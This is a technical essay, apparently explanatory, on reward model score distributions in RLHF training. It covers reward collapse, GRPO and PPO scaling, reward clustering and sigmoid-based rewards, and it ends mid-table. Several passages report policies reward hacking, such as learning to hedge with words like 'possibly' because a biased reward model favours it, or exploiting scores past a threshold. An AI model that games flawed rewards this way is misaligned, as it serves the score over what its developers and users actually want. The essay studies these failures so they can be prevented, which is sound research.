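Take the four bread answers, ranked full, medium, short and wrong, with scores limited to between 0 and 1. We add up the Bradley-Terry loss over all six pairs and compare two sets of scores:

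| Answer | Evenly spaced scores | Scores in two clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.67 | 1 |
| Short | 0.33 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| **Total loss** | **2.76** | **2.64** |

The clumped scores have the lowest possible loss. Raising the medium answer's score widens its gap over two worse answers and narrows its gap below only one better answer. As a result, the short but correct answer gets the same score as the wrong one.

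With more responses, the middle fills in. For a very long ranking, the best solution has about 38% of scores at each end of the range and spreads the remaining 23% almost evenly between them. The shape depends on what training maximises for each pair:

| Quantity maximised for each pair | Best distribution of scores between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| The gap itself | Half at 0 and half at 1 |
| Log of the sigmoid of the gap (Bradley-Terry) | About 38% at each end, the rest almost even |
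| Log of the gap | Continuous, with a peak at each end |
| Minus one divided by the gap | Even throughout |

None of these distributions depends on the prompt. Ten poems of gradually increasing quality would get the same ten scores as five right and five wrong answers to an arithmetic problem, if raters had ranked each set from best to worst. This effect is called reward collapse. One way to avoid it is to use different functions of the gap for different kinds of prompt.

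Reward collapse depends on strong assumptions. Raters must rank the same number of responses to every prompt, and the network must be flexible enough and trained long enough to reach the best solution for each prompt separately. Fewer scores sit at the extremes when the allowed range is wider. If scores can vary over 10 points instead of 1, the Bradley-Terry solution has only about a tenth of the scores at each end.

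Most reward models have no fixed range, and many datasets contain only one pair per prompt. Stopping training early or penalising large weights limits the scores more loosely, so the exact solutions above no longer apply. Nearly identical score distributions for very different training prompts would be a strong sign of reward collapse. If the scores had two peaks for maths answers and one for poems, that would count against it.

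### Raters who disagree in groups

Raters may also belong to groups with different tastes, but an ordinary reward model trained on their choices does not produce one peak for each group.

Suppose 70% of raters like long answers and 30% like short ones, and members of each group choose according to their taste 95% of the time. Trained on either group alone, the reward model would put the long and short answers 2.94 points apart, in opposite directions. Trained on everyone, it would learn that raters choose the long answer 68% of the time, which gives a gap of only 0.75. If the groups were equal in size, the gap would be zero. **Group disagreement therefore narrows the scores of an ordinary reward model.**

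Many judgments of one response can still form two peaks, as they did in the human ratings that Wang and colleagues examined. They attribute most disagreement in preference data to real differences in what people prefer. A reward model can represent those differences only if it predicts a distribution instead of a single number, and the available methods differ in which distribution shapes they allow.

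Some models predict the mean and variance of a Gaussian. If half the raters gave a response 1 and half gave it 4, the best-fitting Gaussian would have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so it would peak at a score no rater gave. Other models predict a probability for each of several score categories, so they can represent two peaks if the categories are fine enough.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) predicts quantiles, which are the scores below which given shares of the distribution fall. To train the prediction q for a quantile at share t, quantile regression uses the loss

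t · (y − q) if the rating y is above q, and (1 − t) · (q − y) if it is below

When t is 0.9, the loss for guessing too low is nine times the loss for guessing too high by the same amount, so the average loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below q. For the response with ratings of 1 and 4, the predicted quantiles from 10% to 40% would all be 1 and those from 60% to 90% would all be 4, and the jump between them would show that the ratings form two groups.

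The paper proposes using these predictions for risk-aware reinforcement learning, which can consider the chance of a low score as well as the average. Wang and colleagues object that Gaussians, categories and fixed sets of quantiles all restrict the shape of the distribution in advance. This is a serious limitation for a single Gaussian, which cannot have two peaks, but it matters less for quantiles, because a finer grid can show more detail.

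To test whether groups of raters cause the two peaks, researchers need several ratings of each response and a record of who gave them. If they do, each group's ratings of a response should form a single peak, and two peaks should appear only when the groups are combined. If the raters are instead split at random, each half should still show both peaks.

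## When does the spread of scores matter for training?

Chu counts a more concentrated score distribution as an improvement. We can test that assumption by halving every score. This makes the distribution half as wide but doesn't change the responses' ranking or quality. Under GRPO with division by the standard deviation, training proceeds exactly as before. Under PPO, halving the scores has much the same effect as doubling the KL penalty.

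### Two clusters under a KL penalty

The earlier formula for two Gaussian clusters, from Faria and Smith, follows from the factor exp(R/β) that the best policy applies to each response. All responses with the same score r get the same factor. If p(r) is the density of scores under the reference policy, the density under the best policy is therefore proportional to p(r) · exp(r/β). For one cluster with mean μ and variance σ², the exponent is

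−(r − μ)² / (2σ²) + r/β

Completing the square turns this into

−(r − μ − σ²/β)² / (2σ²) + μ/β + σ²/(2β²)

The first term gives the shift in the mean, with the variance unchanged. The other two don't contain r, so they only change the cluster's share of the responses.

Suppose 70% of scores lie in a cluster around 0 and 30% in a cluster around 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and β is 1. Both means rise by 0.25. The variances are equal, so the odds of the upper cluster grow by a factor of exp(2), or 7.4, and its share rises from 30% to 76%. The average score rises from 0.60 to 1.77. Of that 1.17-point increase, 0.92 comes from moving responses into the upper cluster and 0.25 from favouring higher scores within each cluster.

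| β | Share in upper cluster | Gain from changing clusters | Gain within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 1.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 1.40 | 2.50 |

As β falls, the gain from moving responses into the upper cluster levels off, because eventually they are all there, while the gain within clusters keeps growing. The last row relies on the far tail of the Gaussian fit, but the trend begins well before that row.

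If we halve the scores and leave β at 1, the upper cluster grows only to 54%, as it would if we had kept the original scores and doubled β to 2. This is because the best policy depends on R and β only through the ratio R/β. Narrowing the scores without lowering β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, and this alone can improve the results. Fu and colleagues found that a larger β raised the share of responses a separate judge preferred. A fair test of a narrower reward would compare it with the original reward at a correspondingly larger β.

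Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change the best policy, because the extra factor is the same for every response and cancels in the rescaling. Two peaks that come only from differences between prompts therefore do not change the best policy either.

In their experiments, Faria and Smith chose β to suit the spread of scores. Their method, QAlign, samples from the best policy without training it. It repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onwards, then accepts the new version with a probability that depends on the change in score divided by β. They adjusted β until the method accepted about half of the new versions, which gave β = 1 for their maths reward model and 0.5 for the general one. If the scores had been half as large, half the β would have given the same acceptance rate.

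### The same scores under GRPO and PPO

Halving every score in a GRPO group also halves the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantage (R − μ) / s stays the same. The KL penalty is a separate term in the objective, so its strength relative to the advantages doesn't change. If learned shaping had narrowed Chu's distribution only by rescaling the scores, GRPO would have produced the same updates without it.

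The distance between two tight clusters also drops out. If a share p of the group scores g points higher than the rest, the standard deviation is g · √(p(1 − p)), and the advantages are

√((1 − p) / p) for the high responses and −√(p / (1 − p)) for the low ones

Li, Lan and Qi (2026) derive these formulas in *When Right Meets Wrong* for answers that score 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The formulas also hold for any two tight clusters of scores, because g cancels.

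| High responses in a group of eight | Advantage of a high response | Advantage of a low response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A single high response gets an advantage of 2.65 whether it is 0.1 or 10 points ahead of the others, but the advantage depends heavily on how many responses are in each cluster. Rescaling leaves the advantages unchanged only when it changes every score in the group by the same factor. Sigmoid and rank transformations change some gaps more than others, so they change the advantages.

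PPO works differently because it subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. The full answer about bread outscores the medium one by 0.6 points. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the full answer over the medium one by exp(6), or about 400. Halving the scores reduces this factor to exp(3), or about 20. Some implementations divide PPO's advantages by their standard deviation across the batch. This removes the overall scale, but the reward already includes the KL penalty by then, so halving the scores still weakens them relative to the penalty.

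GRPO also changes that balance when it divides the scores for a prompt by their standard deviation, s, which is roughly equivalent to multiplying β by s for that prompt. If the standard deviation is 2, the KL penalty counts for twice as much as it would without division. If it is 0.1, the penalty counts for a tenth as much, and training changes the policy strongly in response to very small differences in score.

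### Narrow scores and noisy updates

A common argument for narrow scores is that they make updates less noisy. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how noisy updates arise in REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that samples a response and changes its probability in proportion to its score. When scores fluctuate widely, the updates do too, and training can become unstable.

But some of this noise comes from the scores' average level rather than their spread. Consider a policy that gives answers A and B equally often, where A scores 11 and B scores 10. REINFORCE adjusts the log-odds of A by half the score when it samples A and by minus half the score when it samples B, so the updates are +5.5 and −5. They average +0.25, which is in the right direction, but each update is about 20 times that size. If we first subtract the average score of 10.5, both updates become +0.25, so the noise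 disappears even though the scores are still one point apart.

Halving the scores would have halved the average update along with the noise. This has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, which a developer can do directly.

PPO uses its critic's predictions as the baseline, but these are poor at the start of training. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out that the predictions have little covariance with the rewards at this stage, so the variance of the rewards passes into the advantages. Larger variance makes updates more sensitive to clipping and to the KL penalty. In the earlier example with cooking and tax prompts, the pooled scores have a standard deviation of 2.24. A critic that predicts the same value for every prompt leaves all of that spread in the advantages, and even poor cooking answers get mostly positive advantages. Once the critic has learned each topic's average, the standard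 deviation of the advantages falls to 1.

This is a good reason to reduce the spread between prompts, at least early in training. *S2T-RLHF* also claims that the advantages of earlier tokens have much larger variance, but its formula doesn't support this. The formula multiplies the reward's variance by a discount factor that is nearly 1 for every token and, if anything, smaller for earlier ones. Earlier advantages could still be noisier because the critic's predictions there are based on less of the response.

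### Wide scores and faster learning

The opposite argument is that a policy needs spread in the scores to learn anything. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that if a reward model's scores for a policy's responses have low variance, the training objective is almost flat, no matter how accurately the model ranks the responses. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one whose scores vary more.

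A simplified policy shows why. Give it a separate adjustable number for each response, so that raising the number makes that response more likely. Ignoring the KL penalty, the gradient for response y is

π(y | x) · (R(x, y) − V)

where V is the policy's average score on the prompt. If we add up the sizes of these gradients over all responses, we get the average distance of a score from V, which can't exceed the standard deviation. When the scores are nearly equal, every gradient is therefore close to zero.

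For example, one reward model might score the four bread answers 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, ranking all six pairs correctly. Another might score them 2.0, 1.2, 1.4 and −0.6, which swaps the medium and short answers and so ranks only five pairs correctly. But the second model's scores have 87 times the standard deviation and produce far larger gradients.

In this example, learning is slow only because the first model's scores are on a smaller scale. Multiplying them by 87 would fix it, and GRPO's division does something similar automatically. But rescaling can't help if the low variance comes from the policy almost never writing a good answer. If 1% of its answers are good and all the others score the same, 92% of groups of eight contain no good answer, so their scores contribute nothing to the update.

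The spread therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues report that the same reward model can give high variance and work well for one language model, but give low variance and work poorly for another. This limits what we can learn from benchmarks that test reward models separately from the policy they will train, and from Chu's histogram of held-out pairs.

*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, gives a related theorem that under REINFORCE, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the variance of its rewards. The paper uses this result to favour prompts with varied rewards during training. The theorem leaves out the KL penalty and concerns improvement in the reward model's scores, which may differ from improvement in quality.

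High variance at the start also doesn't guarantee fast learning later. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a case where the reward with the higher initial variance trains more slowly. The policy first concentrates on a mediocre response, and this makes the variance collapse. Some invented numbers illustrate the effect:

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Flawed reward |
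|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mediocre | 30% | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Bad | 69% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The true reward has an initial variance of 0.082, compared with 0.010 for the flawed one. But training on the true reward quickly moves the policy towards the mediocre response. If the policy ends up giving that response 99% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, the variance of the true reward is only 0.0016, and progress towards the best response is slow. With the flawed reward, the policy doesn't stall at the mediocre response, so **it reaches the best response sooner despite the lower initial variance**.

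### When the spread is mostly noise

Reward models make errors, so some of the spread among responses to a prompt has nothing to do with quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, argue that GRPO's division makes this problem worse. They write each score as a true value f plus noise with variance τ². The standard deviation used in the division is then roughly

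√(Var(f) + τ²)

If the responses to one prompt differ greatly in quality, most of the spread in their scores is real variation. If they are all equally good, Var(f) is zero and the spread is only noise. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives both groups a standard deviation of 1, so random errors in the second group influence the policy as much as real differences in quality do in the first.

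Suppose the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.2. A prompt whose true values have a standard deviation of 1 then produces scores with a standard deviation of 1.02, while a prompt whose responses are all equally good produces scores with a standard deviation of 0.2. If we subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, the second prompt's advantages are typically about a fifth as large as the first's. Dividing makes them typically the same size, so it amplifies the noise in the second prompt. It also amplifies a small shaping term when the base scores nearly tie.

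Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They trained it on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and scored eight responses per prompt with a Bradley-Terry reward model. A language model judged the results on the first three measures below. The last measure counts how many answers to the same prompt differ in meaning.

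| Measure | GRPO with division | GRPO without division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, unadjusted | 57.0% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Removing the division also helped two variants of GRPO that reward diversity. Every measure improved except one creative writing win rate, which fell by 0.9 points. The change made little difference in maths training with exact right-or-wrong rewards. This fits the paper's explanation that the division amplifies noise, since such rewards contain none.

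The evidence is encouraging but limited, because each result comes from a single trained model and the uncertainty intervals for the two Arena-Hard results overlap slightly. Removing the division also changes the average size of the updates and their balance with the KL penalty, so some of the gain could come from those changes instead of from less noise. Training without the division but multiplying all rewards by one fixed number, chosen to match the average update size, would help separate the two effects.

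### Spread between equally good answers

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the arguments for narrow and wide scores. It argues that spread between answers of different quality helps training, while spread between equally good answers harms it. The harmful spread may include systematic bias as well as random noise. If a reward model consistently scores hedged answers higher than equally correct confident ones, a policy can learn to hedge.

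They measure the two kinds of spread separately:

- **Discriminative ability** is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than a tolerance ε.
- **Specificity** is the probability that the scores of two equally good answers differ by no more than ε.

An ordinary accuracy benchmark pairs a better answer with a worse one and measures only whether the reward model scores the better one higher. A model can therefore do very well on it while giving equally good answers very different scores.

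Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Anyone who won an event at the tennis tournament is an equally correct answer. The table shows ArmoRM's scores for eight answers. The last two columns show the advantages GRPO would calculate if these answers formed a group, first from ArmoRM's scores and then from a reward of 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one.

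| Answer | Correct? | ArmoRM score | GRPO advantage | Advantage with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simona Halep | Yes | 0.074 | +1.39 | +0.58 |
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | 0.084 | +1.90 | +0.58 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | 0.042 | −0.26 | +0.58 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | 0.048 | +0.05 | +0.58 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | 0.031 | −0.83 | +0.58 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | 0.032 | −0.78 | +0.58 |
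| Jack Sock | No | 0.035 | −0.63 | −1.73 |
| Martina Hingis | No | 0.031 | −0.83 | −1.73 |

With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM separates 7 of the 12 pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, so its discriminative ability is 58%. It scores the two answers similarly in only 3 of the 16 pairs of equally good answers, so its specificity is 19%. GRPO would make three correct answers less likely, and it would penalize the answer Cabal, who won the men's doubles, as much as the answer Hingis, who didn't win anything that year.

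Another open reward model, Skywork V1, had a higher discriminative ability of 83%, but its scores for correct answers still ranged from −1.3 for Djokovic to −19.3 for Farah, who scored below Sock, a wrong answer. The two singles champions did well with ArmoRM, so fame may be affecting the scores, although one prompt isn't enough to establish this.

In the two-cluster example, suppose the upper cluster contains correct answers and the lower one wrong answers, and that answers within each cluster are equally good. Then only the gain from moving between clusters is a real improvement. The gain within clusters is spurious, and it makes up about a fifth of the increase in score at β = 1 and nearly two thirds at β = 0.1. The useful share of the original variance, which comes from the gap between clusters, is 77%, and halving all the scores wouldn't change it.

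### Replacing scores with levels

If the problem is spread within a level of quality, one solution is to give every answer at that level the same reward. Viswanathan and colleagues show when this could work in theory. They first assume that a score is a linear function of quality plus an error smaller than half the gap between adjacent levels. The reward model then ranks every unequal pair correctly, but its scores are continuous, so two equally good answers almost never tie. Treating scores within a tolerance as ties helps, but the average of discriminative ability and specificity still can't exceed 5/6. With two levels of quality, a threshold halfway between the levels raises both measures to 100%.

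Real errors can be larger than this, so they also consider Gaussian errors. If ρ is the distance between the two levels in standard deviations, the halfway threshold gives

discriminative ability = Φ(ρ/2)²

specificity = 1 − 2 · Φ(ρ/2) · Φ(−ρ/2)

The two-cluster example has a ρ of 4. The original scores rank 99.8% of unequal pairs correctly, and after thresholding, 95.5% still receive different rewards in the right order. Specificity is also 95.5%. At a ρ of 2, where clusters of equal size stop forming separate peaks, thresholding reduces the share of unequal pairs in the right order from 92% to 71% because many pairs now tie. So a two-peaked distribution can be an advantage if the peaks correspond to quality. Squeezing the peaks together could make the best threshold harder to find.

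In practice, nobody knows the levels in advance. The method that Viswanathan and colleagues propose, called reward clustering, estimates them for each group of responses in three steps:

1. It scores each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal connections or units. This is Monte Carlo dropout, and the variation between runs gives a rough estimate of how uncertain the score is.
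2. For each pair of responses, it treats the scores as Gaussian and calculates the probability that they differ by less than a chosen amount Δ.
3. It forms clusters in which every pair passes a minimum probability p*, ranks the clusters by average score and gives them consecutive whole-number rewards.

For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and p* is 0.8. Two responses that score 4 points apart, each with an estimated standard deviation of 3, have a 92% chance of differing by less than 10, so they can share a cluster. If they score 8 points apart, the chance is 68%, which is below p*, so they can't.

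Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ using only 13 handwritten prompts. For ArmoRM they set it to 0.08, although the eight Wimbledon scores differ by at most 0.053. Unless dropout varied those scores considerably, all eight answers would end up in one cluster. GRPO would then get no training signal from them, which is better than training the model to avoid correct answers but worse than training it to avoid wrong ones.

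Dropout measures how much a score varies between runs, not whether two answers are equally good. A biased reward model may give nearly the same score on every run. The method can still merge the answers affected by the bias if Δ is large enough, but the uncertainty estimate contributes little. Standard reward models are also usually trained without dropout, so Viswanathan and colleagues describe the estimate as inexact but useful.

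### How well reward clustering works

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested the method on prompts with several correct answers, from the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2. They used a tolerance of 10% of the spread within each prompt. Each cell shows the result before and after clustering.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 70.8% → 74.9% |
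| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.7% → 73.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 69.2% → 80.6% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 64.4% → 70.7% |

The average improved for all four models, but GRM and ArmoRM lost a good deal of discriminative ability. The loss is clearer in the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM, because clustering often gave at least one wrong answer the same score as a correct one.

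Simpler methods did no better. Splitting each group at its median raised specificity to about 60% but reduced discriminative ability to about 67%, as expected from a rule that puts half the answers in each level regardless of how many are correct. Averaging four dropout scores barely changed the results for three models and made them worse for GRM.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a separate check, Viswanathan and colleagues varied the number of dropout runs for Skywork V1 from 3 to 12 and found almost no effect. But with the standard four runs, the average in this check was 70.9%, while the main results report 74.9% for what appears to be the same setting. The original scores already achieve 70.8%, so by the lower figure clustering hardly helps this model.

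#### A reward for hedging

The next experiment tested whether clustering could prevent a policy from exploiting a preference for style. The main task was to follow precise instructions, and the unwanted preference was for hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe" over confident ones such as "absolutely". Viswanathan and colleagues built two kinds of training pair. In the first, both responses had the same tone, but only the preferred one followed the instructions. In the second, both were equally correct, and the preferred one hedged. They trained one reward model on a 90–10 mixture of the two kinds and another on an 80–20 mixture, then used each to train policies.

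With the original scores and the 80–20 mixture, the policy learned to follow instructions at first, but then hedged more and more while its accuracy declined. By step 112, its answer to a riddle about a place that is easy to enter and hard to leave included "possibly" in several places where it made little sense. With clustered rewards, the policy settled by step 64 on a sensible answer that named a casino, with only mild hedging. Clustered rewards also preserved accuracy on the main task better.

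With the 90–10 mixture, the original scores still reduced accuracy, but the hedging was less obvious. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well with this mixture but failed badly with the 80–20 mixture. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping can remove the reward for the main task when the unwanted preference is stronger. For example, if a response already reaches the upper limit by following the instructions, the policy gains nothing by following them better, but it can still gain from hedging on responses below the limit.

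The experiment gives fairly direct support to the claim that a spread in scores between equally good answers can teach a model a style. It is also a favourable test for clustering, because the pairs have only two levels of correctness and the style preference is much rarer in the data than the main one. But a rare preference can still have a large effect on the scores. The hedged response won every pair of equally correct responses, so the Bradley-Terry loss sets no upper limit on the points a reward model can give for hedging. With enough training, those points could exceed Δ.

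#### Training with existing reward models

Finally, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using the four open reward models. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from WildChat and half from maths and instruction-following datasets. They sampled eight responses per prompt and ran each setting three times. Across three benchmarks and two values of β, clustering improved performance by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. They report no significant declines in the other 14.

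The results on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, show why the phrase "no significant declines" should be read carefully. The untrained policy scored 47.2%. The ranges below are standard deviations across the three runs.

| Reward model | β | Original scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
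| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 0.01 | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
| ArmoRM | 0.05 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

For Skywork V2 at the higher β, clustering lowered the average by 18 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but only because one of the three runs failed almost completely, which made the standard deviation very large. In that run, the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. Viswanathan and colleagues observed the same failure with the original scores, so clustering may not be the cause. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the failure happens.

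Clustering helps most with the reward models that do the most harm without it. With GRM, the policy gains 6.4 points at the lower β but only 0.5 at the higher one, where the KL penalty already limits how much the policy exploits the scores. With ArmoRM, it gains about 19 and 24 points at the two β values but still scores below the 47.2% it achieved before training.

All these runs use the same language model and training algorithm. Clustering lengthens training by about 15%, and Viswanathan and colleagues also acknowledge that merging responses could slow learning and lower the best performance a policy can reach. The risk should be greatest on tasks such as poetry, where quality varies by degrees and a small difference in score may reflect a real difference in quality.

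## How do hand-designed terms narrow the scores?

Reward clustering computes new levels for each group of responses. Developers more often use simpler methods, such as adding a hand-written term to the score or passing the score through a fixed function. A suitable function can always narrow the distribution, but an added term narrows it only under a particular condition.

### Adding a term

For a base reward R, a shaping term S and a weight α, the variance of the shaped reward is

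Var(R + αS) = Var(R) + α² · Var(S) + 2α · Cov(R, S)

The covariance, Cov(R, S), is positive if responses with a high base reward also tend to get a high shaping term, and negative if they tend to get a low one. The middle term is never negative, so **an added term with a positive weight narrows the distribution only if its covariance with the base reward is negative and large enough to outweigh the middle term**. A bonus for something the reward model already scores highly widens the distribution, and so does a term uncorrelated with the base reward.

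A length penalty can meet the condition because many reward models give longer responses higher scores, and policies trained on those scores tend to write more. Fu and colleagues compared nine versions of PPO training, and all nine policies wrote longer answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 than the starting model, whose answers averaged 899 in length. Five of the nine had already broken down and won almost no comparisons, so their length is weak evidence. But the three most successful policies also wrote more, averaging between 1,073 and 1,207.

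Suppose the base rewards have a standard deviation of 0.80, as in Chu's histogram, and the penalty term has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.5 with the base reward. The covariance is then −0.40. With α = 0.3, the variance is

0.64 + 0.09 − 0.24 = 0.49

so the standard deviation falls from 0.80 to 0.70. A larger weight helps only up to a point. The minimum, 0.69, comes at α = 0.4. At α = 0.8 the standard deviation is back at 0.80, and beyond that the penalty widens the distribution.

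In general, the variance is lowest at α = −Cov(R, S) / Var(S), where it equals

(1 − ρ²) · Var(R)

with ρ the correlation between R and S. This is the variance that remains after a linear regression of the base reward on the shaping term, and no other weight can lower it further. To get from 0.80 to 0.35, the variance must fall to 19% of its original value, so the correlation must be at least 0.90 in size. A length penalty could do this only if length explained 81% of the variation in the base scores, and in that case the reward model would be little more than a word counter.

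The limit also applies to Chu's learned shaping, which is an added term with α = 0.3. To cut the standard deviation by 0.45, the weighted term must have a standard deviation of at least 0.45. The unweighted term then needs at least 1.5, nearly twice that of the base reward. If the learned term had a correlation of −1 with the base reward, it could just be shrinking that reward, which has no effect under GRPO. If the correlation were −0.90, the shaped reward would have a correlation of only 0.44 with the base reward, so most of what the reward model measured would be lost. The reported narrowing is harder to explain because Chu's training objective favours shaped rewards with high entropy, which Chu expects to spread the values out.

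Narrowing the scores of the bread answers can reverse the ranking of the correct ones. The base scores have a correlation of 0.64 with length, and the penalty of half a point per 100 words lowers their standard deviation from 0.97 to 0.76. The minimum, 0.75, occurs at 0.67 points per 100 words. But any rate above 0.40 puts the three correct answers in reverse order, so a developer who chose the rate that gave the narrowest distribution would have reversed them unintentionally.

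### Narrower overall, wider within a prompt

The variance formula holds for any set of responses, so a penalty can narrow the pooled scores while widening the scores for each prompt. Take the cooking and tax prompts again, with average scores of 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1 within each topic. Suppose cooking answers average 300 words and tax answers 100. Within each topic, length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 words and is unrelated to the score. A penalty of one point per 100 words has these effects:

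| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average for cooking | 2 | −1 |
| Average for tax | −2 | −3 |
| Standard deviation within a topic | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 2.24 | 1.50 |

The two topic averages are now 1.8 within-topic standard deviations apart, so the pooled histogram has one peak instead of two. The penalty moved the topics closer together and added noise within each one. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the spread among the scores it compares has grown. Chu's remark that hand-crafted shaping narrowed the scores refers to a pooled histogram, and an effect like this one could explain it.

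An added term can also create peaks. Suppose the base scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.80, and a random half of the responses get a bonus for correct formatting. Once the bonus exceeds 1.6 points (two standard deviations), the shaped rewards have one peak for formatted responses and another for unformatted ones.

### Transforming the score

A score transformation needs no correlation with anything. Multiplying every score by 0.44 takes a standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.35. The common transformations differ mainly in how they treat peaks and high scores:

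| Transformation | Order within a prompt | Two peaks | Gaps between top scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring: subtract a reference score for the prompt | Kept | Kept within a prompt, but peaks due to differences between prompts can disappear | Unchanged |
| Standardising: subtract the running mean, divide by the running standard deviation | Kept | Kept | Scaled like all other gaps |
| Min-max: rescale by the running minimum and maximum | Kept | Kept | Scaled like all other gaps |
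| Clipping: replace scores beyond a limit with the limit | Kept, except that scores beyond a limit tie | Can remove them, but adds a spike at each limit | Zero above the limit |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | Kept | Can merge or create them | Shrink towards zero |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | Kept | Can merge peaks above the reference | Shrink towards zero |
| Rank mapping: replace each score with its rank | Kept | Removed if there are no ties | Depend only on how many responses lie in between |

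Standardising and min-max rescaling are linear, so they leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. In GRPO runs by Fu and colleagues, the original, standardised and min-max rewards gave similar scores throughout training.

Centring doesn't change the gaps between scores for the same prompt, but its effect on the pooled spread depends on the reference. If the reference is the score of a single response sampled from the same distribution, subtracting it removes the variance between prompts from the pooled variance but counts the variance within prompts twice. For the cooking and tax prompts, the pooled variance falls from 5 to 2. If the topics were 1 point apart instead of 4, it would rise from 1.25 to 2. Averaging ten reference scores would bring it down to 1.1 in either case.

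Clipping does the most harm when the limits are based on pooled scores. If the limits are one standard deviation from the pooled mean, at −2.24 and 2.24, about 41% of cooking answers are clipped to the upper limit and 41% of tax answers to the lower one. The best cooking answers then all get the same score, so the policy can no longer learn which of them are better.

The sigmoid can turn one peak into two. It is nearly flat far from zero, so it squeezes a wide range of high scores into a small interval below 1, and low scores into a small interval above 0. A bell curve centred on zero becomes two peaks once its standard deviation exceeds √2 (about 1.41). A reward between 0 and 1 is narrow, since its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, but it can be bimodal even when the base reward is not.

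### Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues call their sigmoid reward Preference As Reward, or PAR. They average it over M responses from the reference policy:

(1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_ref,m)

where r is the base score of the new response and r_ref,m that of reference response m. The default is M = 10, but a single reference worked about as well. Dropping the reference and taking the sigmoid of the raw score worked much worse.

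They give several reasons for limiting the reward. PPO's critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that follow. Very large rewards make the critic harder to train, and its errors carry over into the advantages. High scores are also the least reliable. In their main experiment, reward hacking began once the policy's score passed about 6. The reward model's estimate of the policy's chance of beating the reference matched the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, after which the win rate suddenly dropped. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where training starts, and flattens as the score rises, so the policy learns quickly at first and gains little from very high scores.

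The January 2026 version of the paper adds two theorems about variance, which support the method less than they seem to. The first bounds the variance of the total reward by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is a discount on later rewards, but Fu and colleagues train with γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite. The second shows that the sigmoid has the least variance of all rewards whose average equals the probability of beating the reference. This must be true, because the sigmoid is that probability with no randomness added, and it does not show whether the probability is the right thing to maximise.

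The experiments cover two base models, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, and two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The results below are length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. They are for Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback, with a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. The last column uses the checkpoint with the highest win rate on the paper's own test set.

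| Reward used in PPO | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
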